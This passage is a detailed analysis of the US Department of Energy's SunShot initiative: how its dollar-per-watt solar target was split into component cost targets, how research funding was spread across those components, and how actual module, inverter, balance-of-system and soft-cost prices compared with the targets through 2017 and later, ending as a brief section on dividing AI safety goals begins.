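| Soft costs | $2.69/W | $0.65/W | $2.04/W | 48% |
| Module: higher efficiency | $2.15/W | $1.56/W | $0.59/W | 14% |
| Module: cheaper manufacturing | $1.56/W | $0.54/W | $1.02/W | 24% |
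| Whole system | $5.71/W | $1.50/W | $4.21/W | 100% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Soft costs were $2.69/W, almost twice the target for the whole system, so a home system would have missed the target even if all of its hardware had been free.

The chart splits the module's $1.61 cut between higher efficiency and cheaper manufacturing, which it doesn't do for the other parts. DOE didn't explain the split, but the numbers fit a calculation in which the cost per square meter of module stays the same and only efficiency changes. If efficiency rises from 14.4%, the typical figure Lushetsky used for silicon in 2010, to about 20%, the price falls from $2.15/W to $1.56/W. This is exactly the drop the chart attributes to efficiency. The 20% figure also matches DOE's goal for module efficiency in the 2014 catalog, although the goal in the white paper had been more than 25%.

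However, the division depends on the order of the steps. The two improvements multiply, so each accounts for more of the savings if it comes first. If manufacturing came first, the same savings per square meter would take the module from $2.15/W to about $0.74/W, and raising the efficiency to 20% would then save only $0.20/W. Efficiency would account for 5% of the total cut instead of 14%. The chart also doesn't attribute to efficiency the savings on racks and labor that it produces. Research budgets based on these shares would therefore have depended partly on how DOE happened to draw the chart.

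DOE made a similar chart for solar thermal (CSP) plants, but in cents per kilowatt-hour, with the cost of electricity falling from 21 cents to 6. The field of mirrors goes from 9 cents to 2, heat storage from 5 to 1, the power plant from 4 to 2, and the receiver and heat transfer system from 3 to 1. These cuts range from 50% to 80%, so DOE didn't apply one percentage to every part. The programs listed include a general research call, for which DOE awarded $44.1 million, and a $10.5 million university program on fluids that withstand high temperatures. An advantage of using the cost of electricity instead of the price per watt is that a more expensive part can still count as progress if it lets the plant produce more electricity.

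### Programs for the module

In April 2011, two months after the launch, DOE offered nearly $170 million over three years through four calls for proposals. Two of the calls were for solar cells, with $39 million for the Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency (F-PACE), run jointly with the National Science Foundation, and $30 million for Next Generation PV (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Nearly $170 Million in Available Funding to Advance Solar Energy*, 2011).

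F-PACE funded work on cells that companies already sold or soon would. One suggested project was to replace some of the indium in thin-film cells with gallium, which was much cheaper, without losing efficiency. Next Generation PV funded earlier-stage laboratory work on new materials and designs. *SunShot program earmarks $170M for PV projects* reported that DOE hoped this research would lead to systems costing less than $1/W after 2020. The chart lists Next Generation PV as a way to reach the 2020 target, but much of the program's benefit could come only later.

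DOE chose the winners that September. DOE's *Advanced Solar Technology Award Selections for the SunShot Initiative* (2011) lists 18 F-PACE projects worth $35.8 million in total. Nearly half of the money went to two thin-film materials, cadmium telluride and CIGS (copper indium gallium selenide), which fits the white paper's view that thin films had the most room to improve. The 23 Next Generation projects were smaller, totaling $24.5 million, and some were ambitious. Bandgap Engineering received $750,000 to work toward a 36% efficient all-silicon cell, well above the 29% limit for an ordinary silicon cell. The University of California, Irvine, received $1.4 million for a 10% efficient prototype made of iron pyrite (fool's gold).

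The slides mention another efficiency program then in preparation, with the goal of demonstrating a 25% efficient cell by 2015.

The manufacturing step had a much larger budget. Shortly before the April calls, DOE awarded $112.5 million over five years through its PV Manufacturing Initiative. Of this, $62.5 million went to a consortium managed by Sematech, the semiconductor industry's research group, to bring CIGS modules to market faster. A university consortium in the San Francisco Bay Area and the company SVTC Technologies received $25 million each. DOE also awarded $34.6 million to three companies through SUNPATH, a program that helped companies move from a pilot line to their first full-size factory.

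Ramesh explained to pv magazine why new manufacturers needed this help. A factory able to produce 100 megawatts of modules a year cost about $100 million, and an American bank might charge a young company 10% or 12% interest. In China, it could borrow at very low interest or none. If the company paid off the factory over seven years, the period the white paper used, that $1 per watt of yearly output would add 14 cents to the price of each watt with no interest, and 22 cents at 12% interest. The white paper had allowed only 10 cents, so expensive loans alone could have ruled out a 50-cent module.

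But some of the manufacturing money was for American jobs and industrial strength, which the price targets didn't measure. The chart lists these programs under "PV Made in the USA", and a cheap module from China would have lowered the price of an American solar plant just as much as one from Ohio. Ramesh said in the same interview that "forces beyond DOE" were setting module prices, meaning the world market and big Chinese companies. If so, DOE had less influence over the price of modules than over that of any other component, even though it was spending the most on them.

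### Programs for power electronics

The clearest numerical targets came from Solar ADEPT (Solar Agile Delivery of Electrical Power Technology), a program run by ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk research. In *Power Electronics*, ARPA-E program director Rajeev Ram gave separate targets for four kinds of converter.

| Type | Cost target | Power | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converters inside a module | $0.05/W | More than three per module | A single chip |
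| Microinverter for homes | $0.20/W | Over 250 watts | Under 2 pounds |
| Lightweight inverter for commercial roofs | Under $0.10/W | 100 kilowatts | Under 50 pounds |
| Inverter for large plants | $0.10/W | Over 2 megawatts | Under 1,000 pounds |

All four had to deliver more than 98% of the electricity they received. The white paper had put existing losses at about 4%, so ARPA-E wanted to cut them at least in half. The weight limits were stricter. A one-megawatt inverter weighed over 10,000 pounds at the time, and the new one had to handle twice the power at less than a tenth of the weight. Ram put the price of a one-megawatt inverter at 20 cents per watt and attributed 40% of it to magnetic components. Smaller magnetic components would make the inverter both lighter and cheaper, which explains the focus on weight.

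ARPA-E's target for large plants is 10 cents per watt, the same as in the white paper. Its target for homes is 20 cents, while the funding chart allows 12 cents for power electronics. A microinverter could therefore meet ARPA-E's target and still exceed DOE's component target by two thirds.

The higher limit still makes sense if a microinverter saves more than 8 cents per watt in wiring and labor elsewhere. ARPA-E set different targets for different designs, which avoided some of the trouble caused by a single number for each component. This was fairly easy because one program covered all four designs.

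ARPA-E offered about $10 million for two to five projects, according to the law firm Mintz's *Energy & Clean Technology Alert*. It eventually awarded $14.7 million, according to its 2012 report to Congress, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*. The agency thought the program could cut the cost of power conversion by up to 50% for utilities, the same as going from Ram's 20 cents to 10, and by up to 80% for homeowners.

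One project, at Carnegie Mellon University, received about $1.2 million for a magnetic material that could make the converters in large plants 150 times lighter, according to ARPA-E's *Magnet Technology for Power Converters* (2012). Ideal Power Converters received $2.5 million for inverters that would weigh 98% less and fit on the walls or roofs of commercial buildings. The company Transphorm received $3.6 million for the project described in ARPA-E's *Four Quadrant GaN Switch Enabled Three Phase Grid-Tied Microinverters*.

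DOE's solar office ran its own program for power electronics, Solar Energy Grid Integration Systems – Advanced Concepts (SEGIS-AC). It offered $40 million in April 2011 and awarded $25.9 million to eight projects in September. Only about a third of that money went to projects mainly about cost, such as a 100-megawatt central inverter from Alencon and a microinverter from General Electric. The rest went to inverters that would help the grid handle large amounts of solar power, for instance by communicating with the utility or smoothing changes in voltage.

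That research was worthwhile, because a grid with a lot of solar power needs such inverters. But the research doesn't make inverters cheaper, and the extra functions could make them more expensive. The mismatch probably reflects how the U.S. Department of Energy divided its work. The department's *Solar Program* groups power electronics and balance of system under the cost of connecting solar power to the grid, so the same staff were pursuing two goals, only one of which appears in the chart.

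The two power electronics programs also overlapped. Solar Power Management's *SolarBridge Technologies wins US DOE grant* reports that microinverter maker SolarBridge won an ARPA-E grant shortly after receiving $2.3 million from SunShot. DOE later wrote that it coordinated SunShot with ARPA-E to prevent duplication. The two grants may have paid for different stages of the work.

### Programs for BOS hardware

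The largest of the four April calls was for balance of system, at $60 million. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) awarded $42.4 million of it for hardware under the name Extreme Balance of System Hardware Cost Reductions (BOS-X). Another $13.6 million for soft costs probably came from the same call, since DOE's *Systems Integration Competitive Awards* lists a BOS-X total of $56 million, the sum of the two amounts.

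Three of the nine projects combined solar cells with roofing, and together they received $30.3 million, or 71% of the hardware funding. Dow Chemical got $12.8 million for a product with built-in power electronics that would convert as much as 30% of sunlight to electricity. Solexel and Owens Corning got $13 million for solar shingles, and the roofing company Carlisle got $4.6 million for flexible cells on roofing membranes.

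Both the white paper and the Rocky Mountain Institute's workshop had suggested this approach, but solar roofs don't reduce the cost of ground-mounted plants. The best-known SunShot target was a dollar per watt for large plants, and BOS costs had to fall further than the cost of any other part of those plants. Only two of the nine projects were clearly for ground-mounted systems: $4.5 million for Amonix to develop trackers for modules that concentrate sunlight, and $0.9 million for Zep Solar to develop structural parts. A later U.S. Department of Energy list of active projects includes only five of the nine, and neither of these two.

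General Electric received $1.6 million for strings of prewired modules that unfold on site. Of the nine projects, this came closest to the automated installation machine that the white paper had compared to a combine harvester.

### How soft costs became a separate target

The white paper set a single target of 40 cents per watt for all balance-of-system costs. That worked as long as DOE was thinking about large plants, where racks, wiring and labor made up most of those costs, but soft costs are a much larger share of the cost of small home systems.

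DOE asked the public in December 2010 how to spend money on reducing BOS costs, and held workshops on both hardware and non-hardware costs in February 2011. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Initiative* (2011), a call for proposals from that June, reports the conclusion that non-hardware costs and market barriers were among the most significant obstacles to meeting the SunShot goals. It estimates these costs at 30% to 40% of the price of a rooftop system. The later funding chart implies 47%, probably because it also counts the installer's overhead and profit.

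SunShot had difficulty deciding whom to fund to reduce non-hardware costs, because more than 18,000 local authorities issued permits, more than 5,000 utilities had their own rules, and thousands of companies sold and installed systems. A better permit form has to be adopted by one town after another, whereas a company that invents a cheaper inverter can sell it everywhere.

The funding chart set a separate target for soft costs, meaning costs other than hardware, for homes. In 2013, NREL published a roadmap that further divided the soft-cost targets for homes and commercial buildings. A single soft-cost target would have been hard to use because it would have covered very different programs, such as training building inspectors and helping installers find customers.

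The chart lists more programs under soft costs than under any other step, followed by the words "more to come". Some of these programs were only loosely related to the price of a home system. Solar Forecasting, for example, helped utilities predict when clouds would reduce output. Plug and Play funded hardware that would let a homeowner install solar panels much like a household appliance, with no permit. The Solar Instructor Training Network included a project that began in January 2010, seven months before the workshop on the dollar target. DOE evidently built the chart partly by sorting programs it already had.

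The seven awards for non-hardware costs matched the target more closely. Clean Power Finance received $3 million for an online database of local permit requirements, and SolarTech received $2.5 million to write model codes and procedures for faster installation. Even among these awards, utility-scale projects were the second-largest type of beneficiary. Boise State University received $2.8 million for software to help developers choose sites for such projects.

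DOE targeted soft costs more precisely as it developed its plans for a prize. In the slides, it proposed $10 million in prizes for the first three teams to install about 1,000 home systems at a total price of $2/W without incentives, and noted that German home systems already sold for about $2.44/W. When DOE launched the prize in September 2012, it replaced the total-price target with a required average non-hardware cost of $1/W across at least 6,000 rooftop installations. This was a better test because teams had to improve their own business and could no longer get much of the way to the prize by waiting for modules to become cheaper.

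### The Rooftop Solar Challenge

DOE's main program for reducing local red tape was the Rooftop Solar Challenge, announced on June 1, 2011. It offered a total of $12.5 million to up to 25 teams of local governments, with awards between $250,000 and $1 million. Each team had to represent at least 500,000 people and contribute at least 10% of its project's cost.

Ramesh told pv magazine that a permit cost $150 and took two hours in some cities, but cost $2,500 and took nine months in others. On a 5-kilowatt system, those costs equal 3 cents and 50 cents per watt, and 50 cents is most of the soft-cost target. Solar companies, which had an interest in a high estimate, told DOE that better permitting could save up to $1/W in all. Even if they were right, permitting would have provided only about half of the $2.04 cut that the chart required.

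In this call, DOE scored teams' rules and procedures out of 1,000 points and didn't ask them to lower the price of a solar system by any particular amount.

| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Permitting process | 460 |
| Process for connecting to the grid | 110 |
| Technical and legal standards for connecting to the grid | 100 |
| Rules for crediting owners for power they send to the grid | 100 |
| Financing options | 150 |
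| Planning and zoning | 80 |

Teams scored themselves when they applied and again at the end. They needed at least 800 points to qualify for a possible second phase, for which DOE expected to provide another $25 million to $30 million. If a team included several towns, the lowest-scoring town determined the result, so a good permit office in one town couldn't make up for a bad one in another. At least two home installers and two commercial installers had to confirm parts of each score, and DOE also planned its own checks.

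A score has advantages over a price here. A city can shorten its permit form, but it cannot control what a local company charges for installation. Module prices were also falling quickly, so solar systems would have become cheaper even in a city that changed nothing. And DOE wanted to let cities improve in different ways, which is easier when each improvement earns points.

The disadvantage was that nobody could convert the points into cents. DOE stated that the weights reflected what local teams could reasonably change, not which areas mattered most for the solar market. The permit fee, the only item in the permitting category that is itself a price, was worth 30 points out of 1,000, while the application procedure and the waiting time were worth 110 each. This weighting may have been sensible, since delay costs installers money, but the call contains no estimate of how much a day of waiting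 adds to the price per watt.

A team could go from 500 points to 800 without anyone knowing how much closer homes were to the 65-cent target. It could also do good work and still fail, because the two sets of standards worth 200 points depended largely on state rules, and a team that earned no points for them would have needed a perfect score on everything else.

DOE made 22 awards totaling $12 million in the first round. In the second round, it awarded $12.2 million to eight teams, less than half of what the original call had led applicants to expect.

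### Each step's share of the money

The first Rooftop Solar Challenge offered $12.5 million toward a $2.04 cut, while the PV Manufacturing Initiative awarded $112.5 million toward a $1.02 cut. This comparison is somewhat unfair because other programs also supported both steps. The next table therefore groups the federal awards from fiscal years 2011 and 2012 by the step under which DOE's chart lists them. The amounts come from the appendix to the 2014 catalog, with ARPA-E's $14.7 million added.

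| Step | Share of the needed cut | Federal awards | Share of the money | Money per cent of needed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power electronics | 7% | $26 million | 7% | $0.9 million |
| BOS hardware | 6% | $49 million | 13% | $1.8 million |
| Soft costs | 48% | $78 million | 20% | $0.4 million |
| Module: higher efficiency | 14% | $65 million | 17% | $1.1 million |
| Module: cheaper manufacturing | 24% | $164 million | 43% | $1.6 million |

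These figures are approximate. SEGIS-AC appears under two steps, so the table counts half of its funding under each. The table leaves out the SunShot Incubator, which funded young companies and appears under four of the five steps, and two programs that the appendix doesn't list. The appendix also excludes national laboratory funding. Including that funding would probably reduce the soft-cost share, since about half of DOE's nearly $200 million portfolio of PV research in 2014 was at those laboratories.

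Soft costs made up almost half of the needed price cut but received a fifth of the funding. For each cent the price had to fall, DOE spent about four times as much on manufacturing as on soft costs. Without Solar Forecasting and Plug and Play, the soft-cost share of funding falls to about 14%.

When pv magazine asked Ramesh which projects had the most potential to cut costs, he wouldn't rank them. He said hardware research costs more because it needs expensive equipment, such as a machine for growing crystals one atomic layer at a time, while someone working on soft costs needs a computer or some databases. The budgets therefore didn't reflect DOE's priorities, he said, and all of the activities were "equally important".

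DOE's awards don't support this explanation very well. The seven projects on non-hardware costs received an average of $1.9 million each, about the same as the average F-PACE project and considerably more than the average Next Generation project, at $1.1 million. Module funding was high because of three manufacturing awards, which averaged $38 million. Even if non-hardware projects had been much cheaper, DOE could have used the savings to fund more of them, and with 18,000 local authorities issuing permits, there were many places to try them.

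A better defense of the budget is that the chart describes only homes. For large plants, the module accounted for half of the price cut in the white paper's figures, not far from the 60% of the money it received. A cheaper module also helps every kind of system, while a simpler city permit helps only rooftop systems. Another defense is that DOE should have spent each additional dollar where it would lower prices the most, rather than matching each component's share of the money to its share of the cut. A lack of money may not have been what kept towns from changing their permit rules.

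But that second argument requires an estimate of how much each program would lower prices, and DOE's chart gives only the cut that each group of programs had to produce together. Someone reading it in 2012 could see that soft costs had to fall by $2.04, but not how much of that the Rooftop Solar Challenge was supposed to deliver.

The U.S. Department of Energy later shifted funding toward soft costs. Its list of soft-cost awards includes about $26 million announced in 2011 and about $98 million announced in 2015 and 2016, of which $24 million was for national laboratories.

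## What happened to the price of each component

On September 12, 2017, three years ahead of the deadline, the Department of Energy announced that large solar plants had reached the SunShot target. Its *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) gave the result as an average of 6 cents per kWh and didn't mention a dollar per watt. Rooftop systems were still above their goals. The department's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017), from the same day, put commercial systems at 11 cents against a goal of 8, and home systems at 16 cents against a goal of 10.

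The numbers came from NREL's annual price benchmark. In *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark*, Fu, Feldman and colleagues (2017) added up the cost of equipment, labor and overhead for a 100-megawatt plant built in the first quarter of 2017. The total was $1.03/W with fixed mounts and $1.11/W with mounts that track the sun. DOE had set its $1.00/W target in 2010 dollars, which is about $1.14/W in 2017 dollars by the conversion in NREL's tables, so both totals were below the target.

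### Large plants against the 50/10/40 split

The next table gives all prices in 2010 dollars to correct for inflation. Fu and colleagues list the tracking plant's component prices in 2010 dollars. The fixed column converts their 2017 prices, and its BOS figure is the total minus the module and the inverter.

| | Target | Fixed mounts, 2017 | Tracking mounts, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 50 cents | 31 cents | 31 cents |
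| Power electronics | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| BOS | 40 cents | 54 cents | 61 cents |
| Total | $1.00/W | $0.90/W | $0.97/W |

The module cost 19 cents per watt less than its target and power electronics cost 5 cents less, but the balance of system (BOS) cost 14 cents more than its target with fixed mounts and 21 cents more with tracking. If the module and power electronics had only met their targets, the fixed-mount plant would have cost $1.14/W.

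For the tracking plant, the 61 cents of BOS consists of 22 cents for racks and wiring, 12 for labor, and 27 for overhead, permits, land, sales tax and profit. DOE staff had hoped to get labor down to 5 cents. The 27 cents includes some of the savings on modules, which developers kept as profit. According to Fu and colleagues, developers' profit margins had risen since 2016 because falling module prices let them keep more money and still submit competitive bids.

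Cheap modules also made the inverter's cost per watt look lower. Developers in 2017 installed about 1.3 watts of modules for each watt of inverter, up from 1.1 in 2010, because modules were now cheap enough that they could afford to waste some output in the sunniest hours. At the old ratio, the inverter would have cost about a cent more per watt of modules. Fu and colleagues still assumed that the inverter would last only 15 years, half of what the white paper had required.

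DOE had already revised the split by then. In *Technology Advances Needed for Photovoltaics to Achieve Widespread Grid Price Parity*, Jones-Albertus, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave updated targets of 40 cents for the module, 10 for the inverter and 60 for BOS and overhead, or $1.10/W in all. Two years later, the actual costs for a fixed plant were close to these targets, at 35, 6 and 62 cents in that year's dollars. They justified the higher total by cheaper financing and new targets for the rate at which modules lose output, although inflation since 2010 would account for most of the extra 10 cents.

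They also drew curves showing the combinations of module price, efficiency and durability that would produce electricity at 6 cents per kWh. An extremely efficient and long-lasting module could cost as much as $1.00/W and still meet the goal. A module that lasted only 10 years and lost 2% of its output each year would need an efficiency of at least 26% even if it were free. Unlike three separate price targets, such curves allow for tradeoffs between parts.

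Whether plants met the goal in cents per kWh depends on the type of mount and on which year's dollars are used. In Kansas City, which DOE used as its average location, electricity without subsidies cost 5.6 cents per kWh from the tracking plant and 6.1 cents from the fixed plant, in 2017 dollars. In 2010 dollars, the figures were 5.0 and 5.5 cents.

DOE did not raise its goal of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for inflation, because wholesale electricity prices had stayed flat or fallen since 2010. An adjusted goal of about 6.7 cents would have been easier to meet. But NREL had also switched its benchmark from fixed to tracking plants in 2016, when most new plants tracked the sun. The official target assumed fixed mounts, and with those the price of electricity was still a tenth of a cent above the 6-cent goal.

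Large plants met the target per watt in 2010 dollars, and per kilowatt-hour for a tracking plant. Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* reported that the average price was "under $1 per watt", which is true only after correcting for inflation. Prices also varied by location. A tracking plant produced electricity at 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in Tucson but 6.7 cents in Newark, New Jersey.

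### How much the result depended on the benchmark

Fu and colleagues modeled a larger plant than most developers were building. The average plant in 2015 was 29 megawatts with fixed mounts and 37 with tracking. For those sizes, their model gives $1.17/W and $1.25/W, or about $1.02 and $1.09 in 2010 dollars, so a typical plant would have narrowly missed the target. They also assumed non-union labor and left out the additional fee that many developers charge.

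The module price matters more. Fu and colleagues used the spot price for March 2017, 35 cents per watt, which was 46% lower than a year earlier. pv magazine's *NREL* (2017) attributed the drop largely to a mismatch between supply and demand in China, which was hurting manufacturers. Developers who had signed contracts earlier were paying more. In the first quarter of 2016, a year before the benchmark, the module still cost 57 cents per watt in 2010 dollars and a tracking plant cost $1.35 per watt, both above their targets.

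A module price of 35 cents per watt could last only if it covered the cost of making the module, and it roughly did. In slides that accompany the benchmark, Fu and colleagues estimated the full manufacturing cost in Southeast Asia at about 35 cents, down from 63 cents two to three years before. Costs had been falling for years, and the oversupply quickly pushed prices down to the same level.

The white paper had allowed 11 of the module's 50 cents for the manufacturer's margin. If manufacturers had earned the same percentage in 2017, the module would have sold for about 45 cents, or 39 cents in 2010 dollars, still well below the target. The fixed plant would have cost about $0.99/W and the tracking plant about $1.06/W, so only the tracking plant would have missed the one-dollar target without the glut.

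Trade policy was another risk. Two American manufacturers, Suniva and SolarWorld, were asking for tariffs on imported modules when DOE made its announcement. Greentech Media reported that DOE researchers estimated the tariffs could raise the module price to 78 cents per watt and the price of a plant from roughly $1.00 to $1.38 per watt.

### Home systems and soft costs

Home systems missed their target by a wide margin. The next table is also in 2010 dollars, and the parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

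| | Target | First quarter of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 54 cents | 31 cents |
| Power electronics | 12 cents | 17 cents |
| BOS hardware | 19 cents | 31 cents |
| Soft costs | 65 cents | 167 cents |
| Total | $1.50/W | $2.45/W |

Soft costs were more than two and a half times their target and alone exceeded the target for the whole system. The industry had made half of the required cut from the starting figure of $2.69/W in DOE's funding chart, or would have made three fifths of it if measured from NREL's later estimate of $3.21/W for 2010.

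The module figure makes soft costs look somewhat higher than they were, because Fu and colleagues used the factory-gate price for every kind of system and counted later markups as soft costs. Home installers paid 65 to 73 cents per watt for modules with a factory-gate price of 35 cents, mostly because they were still using stock bought at earlier, higher prices. Using the price installers paid would raise the module figure to about 61 cents in 2010 dollars, which misses the target, and lower soft costs to about $1.37/W, still twice DOE's target.

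Finding customers was one of the largest soft costs, at 29 cents per watt for a local installer and 42 cents for a national company, in 2017 dollars. Permits, inspections and grid connection together cost 10 cents per watt by NREL's estimate. Solar companies had told DOE that better permitting could save up to a dollar per watt, but NREL's estimate covers a $400 fee and six hours of office work and excludes sales lost when a permit takes months.

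Some costs rose because of decisions unrelated to SunShot. The 2014 national electrical code required rooftop systems to reduce the voltage in their wiring within ten seconds of a shutdown, to protect firefighters. Fu and colleagues estimated that this added 12 cents per watt to a home system with an ordinary inverter.

The rule also made it more attractive to put electronics on each module. Systems with these electronics made up more than half of the California home market in 2016. Their buyers got better performance in the shade but paid more. A microinverter cost about 34 cents per watt, compared with 13 cents for an ordinary inverter. ARPA-E had aimed for 20 cents. Power electronics for homes missed their target partly because customers preferred the more expensive type.

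DOE reported that home systems were 86% of the way to their 2020 goal and commercial systems 89%. The home figure is correct as a share of the drop DOE wanted, from 52 to 10 cents per kWh, but at 16 cents, electricity from a home system still cost almost 60% more than the target. Commercial systems had an installed price of $1.62/W in 2010 dollars against a target of $1.25/W, again because of BOS, which cost $1.22/W instead of $0.62/W.

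### The predicted route and the actual one

DOE staff were right that a dollar per watt was possible by 2017, their original deadline, but mostly wrong about how the industry would reach that price.

| | What DOE staff expected in 2010 | Benchmark plant in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | Above 25% | 17.5% |
| Lowest price for a silicon module | About 73 cents/W | 31 cents/W |
| Module price per square meter | $125 or less | $54 |
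| Type of module | Probably without thick glass or much purified silicon | Ordinary multicrystalline silicon |

Manufacturers sold modules for less than half the 73-cent floor, even though those modules were less efficient than the one used to calculate it. In the white paper, materials alone could cost up to $68 per square meter, more than the price per square meter of a finished module in 2017.

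According to Fu and colleagues, the difference arose because manufacturers wasted less silicon, built factories for less money, and made more efficient cells. Manufacturers reduced waste partly by replacing wire saws that used an abrasive slurry with diamond-coated wire saws. NREL had modeled a future without sawing, but better saws were sufficient.

The staff had wanted 25% module efficiency partly to reduce the balance-of-system (BOS) cost, the component that missed its target. But reaching 25% wouldn't have closed the gap. If the cost of racks, wiring and labor had fallen in proportion to module area, raising efficiency from 17.5% to 25% would have saved about 10 cents per watt, leaving the tracking plant's BOS cost at 51 cents.

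Outside forecasters did worse than DOE because they got the total price wrong too. In 2013 the consultancy Lux Research predicted that no solar technology would meet the $1/W target by 2020. The firm expected large plants to still cost 13% more than the target in 2030, pv magazine reported. By NREL's figures, a tracking plant cost $2.10/W in late 2012, so Lux was predicting that the price would fall by a little under half over about 17 years, but it fell by more than half in just over four.

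Lushetsky warned that silicon modules might not reach 50 cents until 2030, but they reached it about 13 years earlier. Even forecasters who knew about the progress up to 2015 were too cautious. *On the Path to SunShot* (Woodhouse, Jones-Albertus and colleagues, 2016) described a scenario in which module prices would fall by 29% to 38% between 2015 and 2020. The spot price fell by more than that in a single year. The paper's projection for BOS was more accurate. It expected BOS to provide 54% of the remaining cut for large fixed plants, and BOS provided about half of the cut between 2015 and 2017.

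### What caused the fall

NREL's price series, here for tracking plants in 2010 dollars, shows when each part became cheaper.

| Date of benchmark | Module | Inverter | BOS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | $2.12 | $0.24 | $2.42 | $4.78 |
| Late 2012 | $0.59 | $0.16 | $1.35 | $2.10 |
| Early 2015 | $0.59 | $0.10 | $1.04 | $1.73 |
| Early 2016 | $0.57 | $0.10 | $0.67 | $1.35 |
| Early 2017 | $0.31 | $0.05 | $0.61 | $0.97 |

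For tracking plants, the module and BOS prices each fell by $1.81 over the whole period, although DOE named cheap modules as the main cause of the lower prices. (For fixed plants, which started with lower BOS costs, the module accounted for nearly 60% of the fall.) BOS fell by 75%, the percentage DOE wanted for the whole system, but missed its target because it started much higher than the $1.48 in the white paper.

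The timing suggests that SunShot does not deserve most of the credit for cheap modules. The module price fell from $1.89 in late 2010 to $0.98 in late 2011. DOE launched the initiative in February 2011 and chose the winners of its first cell research awards that September, so hardly any of their work could have reached a factory by the end of the year. By late 2012, 85% of the total fall in the module price had already happened.

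Minh Le, who later directed SunShot, gave VX News three reasons for the lower prices. The first was more than 30 years of DOE funding for research on cell efficiency, which produced over half of the existing world records for solar cells. The second was demand from Germany, which guaranteed a price for solar electricity and so gave manufacturers the confidence to build large factories. The third was manufacturing in Asia, where countries such as China helped companies get capital for even larger factories. When Le entered the industry in 2006, a factory that could make 100 megawatts of modules a year was considered big, but by 2017 a gigawatt was normal.

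Two of these three reasons lie outside the United States, and most of the first predates SunShot. The account is notable because Le, a former head of the program, had reason to emphasize SunShot's role. Le also said that most of the country's solar capacity came from "incremental, but solid, innovation", while the white paper had called for dramatically new ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much efficiency contributed directly. Between the white paper's 2010 silicon module and the 2017 benchmark, efficiency rose from 14.4% to 17.5% and the price fell from $1.70 to $0.31 per watt. As in DOE's funding chart, efficiency's share depends on the order of the steps, and here it is 22% if efficiency improves first and 5% if it improves last. Comparing logarithms avoids the problem:

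**efficiency's share = ln(17.5 ÷ 14.4) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 0.31) ≈ 11%**

The other 89% came from modules becoming cheaper per square meter. The 11% does not include the savings on racks and labor from higher efficiency, which were at most about 7 cents per watt in 2017.

Jessika Trancik's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this kind of accounting in much more detail, with funding from DOE. *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (Trancik, 2020) explains how the group wrote the cost of a solar system as an equation, then derived further equations that divide a change in cost among the variables that changed. The group called changes in variables such as efficiency "low-level" mechanisms and linked them to "high-level" mechanisms such as research, learning from experience and economies of scale.

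Trancik's group also separated hardware from what it calls soft technology, meaning the procedures people use to design, permit and install a system. This differs from separating hardware costs from soft costs, because better hardware can reduce soft costs. For example, a lighter module can take less time to install. The group found that soft technology had changed relatively slowly, which suggests that soft costs can fall without much improvement in these procedures.

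To trace the source of the improvements, the group identified 85 innovations and matched each to the variables it affected. It found that solar power had benefited from progress in other industries. It also compared policies in the United States, Germany, Japan and China, and treated research funding and support for larger markets as complementary. Trancik reviews earlier work that offers a reason for the difference between hardware and soft costs. Manufacturers share knowledge and equipment through international supply chains, so an improvement in one country soon spreads, while soft costs depend on local installers, lenders and rules. This fits the results for SunShot, since American homes benefited from cheaper manufacturing in China but not from faster installation in Germany.

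None of this shows how much SunShot itself achieved. When the research firm GTM reported prices below a dollar per watt in January 2017, Wesoff (2017) asked in *SunShot $1 per Watt Solar Cost Goal* how crucial DOE had been. Le extrapolated that prices would reach $1/W in 2025 without SunShot, but forecasts at the time underestimated how quickly module prices would fall worldwide. Comparing 2017 with 2025 therefore credits SunShot with much of the price decline that German buyers and Chinese factories brought about.

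SunShot could more plausibly have affected the price of BOS, which is largely local. That price fell by 74 cents a watt between late 2012 and early 2017, compared with 28 cents for the module. But DOE had spent most of its early money on modules, and most of its BOS hardware awards went to solar roofing, which isn't used in ground-mounted plants. Larger plants and more experienced builders probably explain the drop better. DOE may also have helped in ways other than its awards, such as by convincing companies that a dollar per watt was worth planning for, but the price data can't confirm that.

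### Prices since 2017

In current dollars, the price of large plants has hardly changed since the announcement. Rethink Research gives the totals from DOE's 2024 benchmark as $1.12/W for large plants, $1.51/W for commercial systems and $3.15/W for home systems. In 2010 dollars, these are roughly $0.79, $1.06 and $2.22. Large plants were well below their original target, and commercial systems appear to have met theirs. Four years after the deadline, home systems were almost 50% above their target of $1.50.

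These comparisons are approximate because DOE changed its method. NLR's *Q1-2024 Solar Cost Benchmarks* gives both a price for current market conditions, which is used here, and a price that companies could sustain in a stable market. It also prices some parts in their natural units, such as dollars per square meter for racks, so that analysts can see how a more efficient module affects the rest of the system. DOE has replaced its annual benchmark report with a spreadsheet model, according to pv magazine's *U.S. government releases bottom-up solar pricing tool* (2024).

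*Utility-Scale Solar, 2024 Edition* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2024), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, also shows a fall in the cost of completed American plants. According to REGlobal's summary, plants that opened in 2023 cost an average of $1.08/W, or about $0.77/W in 2010 dollars. This was 75% less than in 2010, the same cut that DOE had advertised. Nearly all of the new capacity used sun-tracking mounts.

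American module prices no longer simply follow the world market. NREL put the global price at about 11 cents per watt in early 2024, while the average American price a few months earlier was 31 cents. Rethink Research blames trade disruptions for offsetting the gains from more efficient modules. TaiyangNews' *Anza* reports a median American price of 28.5 cents between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 26 cents the previous March. The 28.5-cent price is about 19 cents in 2010 dollars, less than half of SunShot's module target. Without adjusting for inflation, it is well over twice the 2024 global price.

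## How AI safety goals have been divided so far

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through people's misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Companies and governments have set ambitious goals for this research, some with shorter deadlines than SunShot's. None of the goals in the table divides a measurable safety target into numerical parts, whereas DOE divided its one-dollar-per-watt target into component cost targets.

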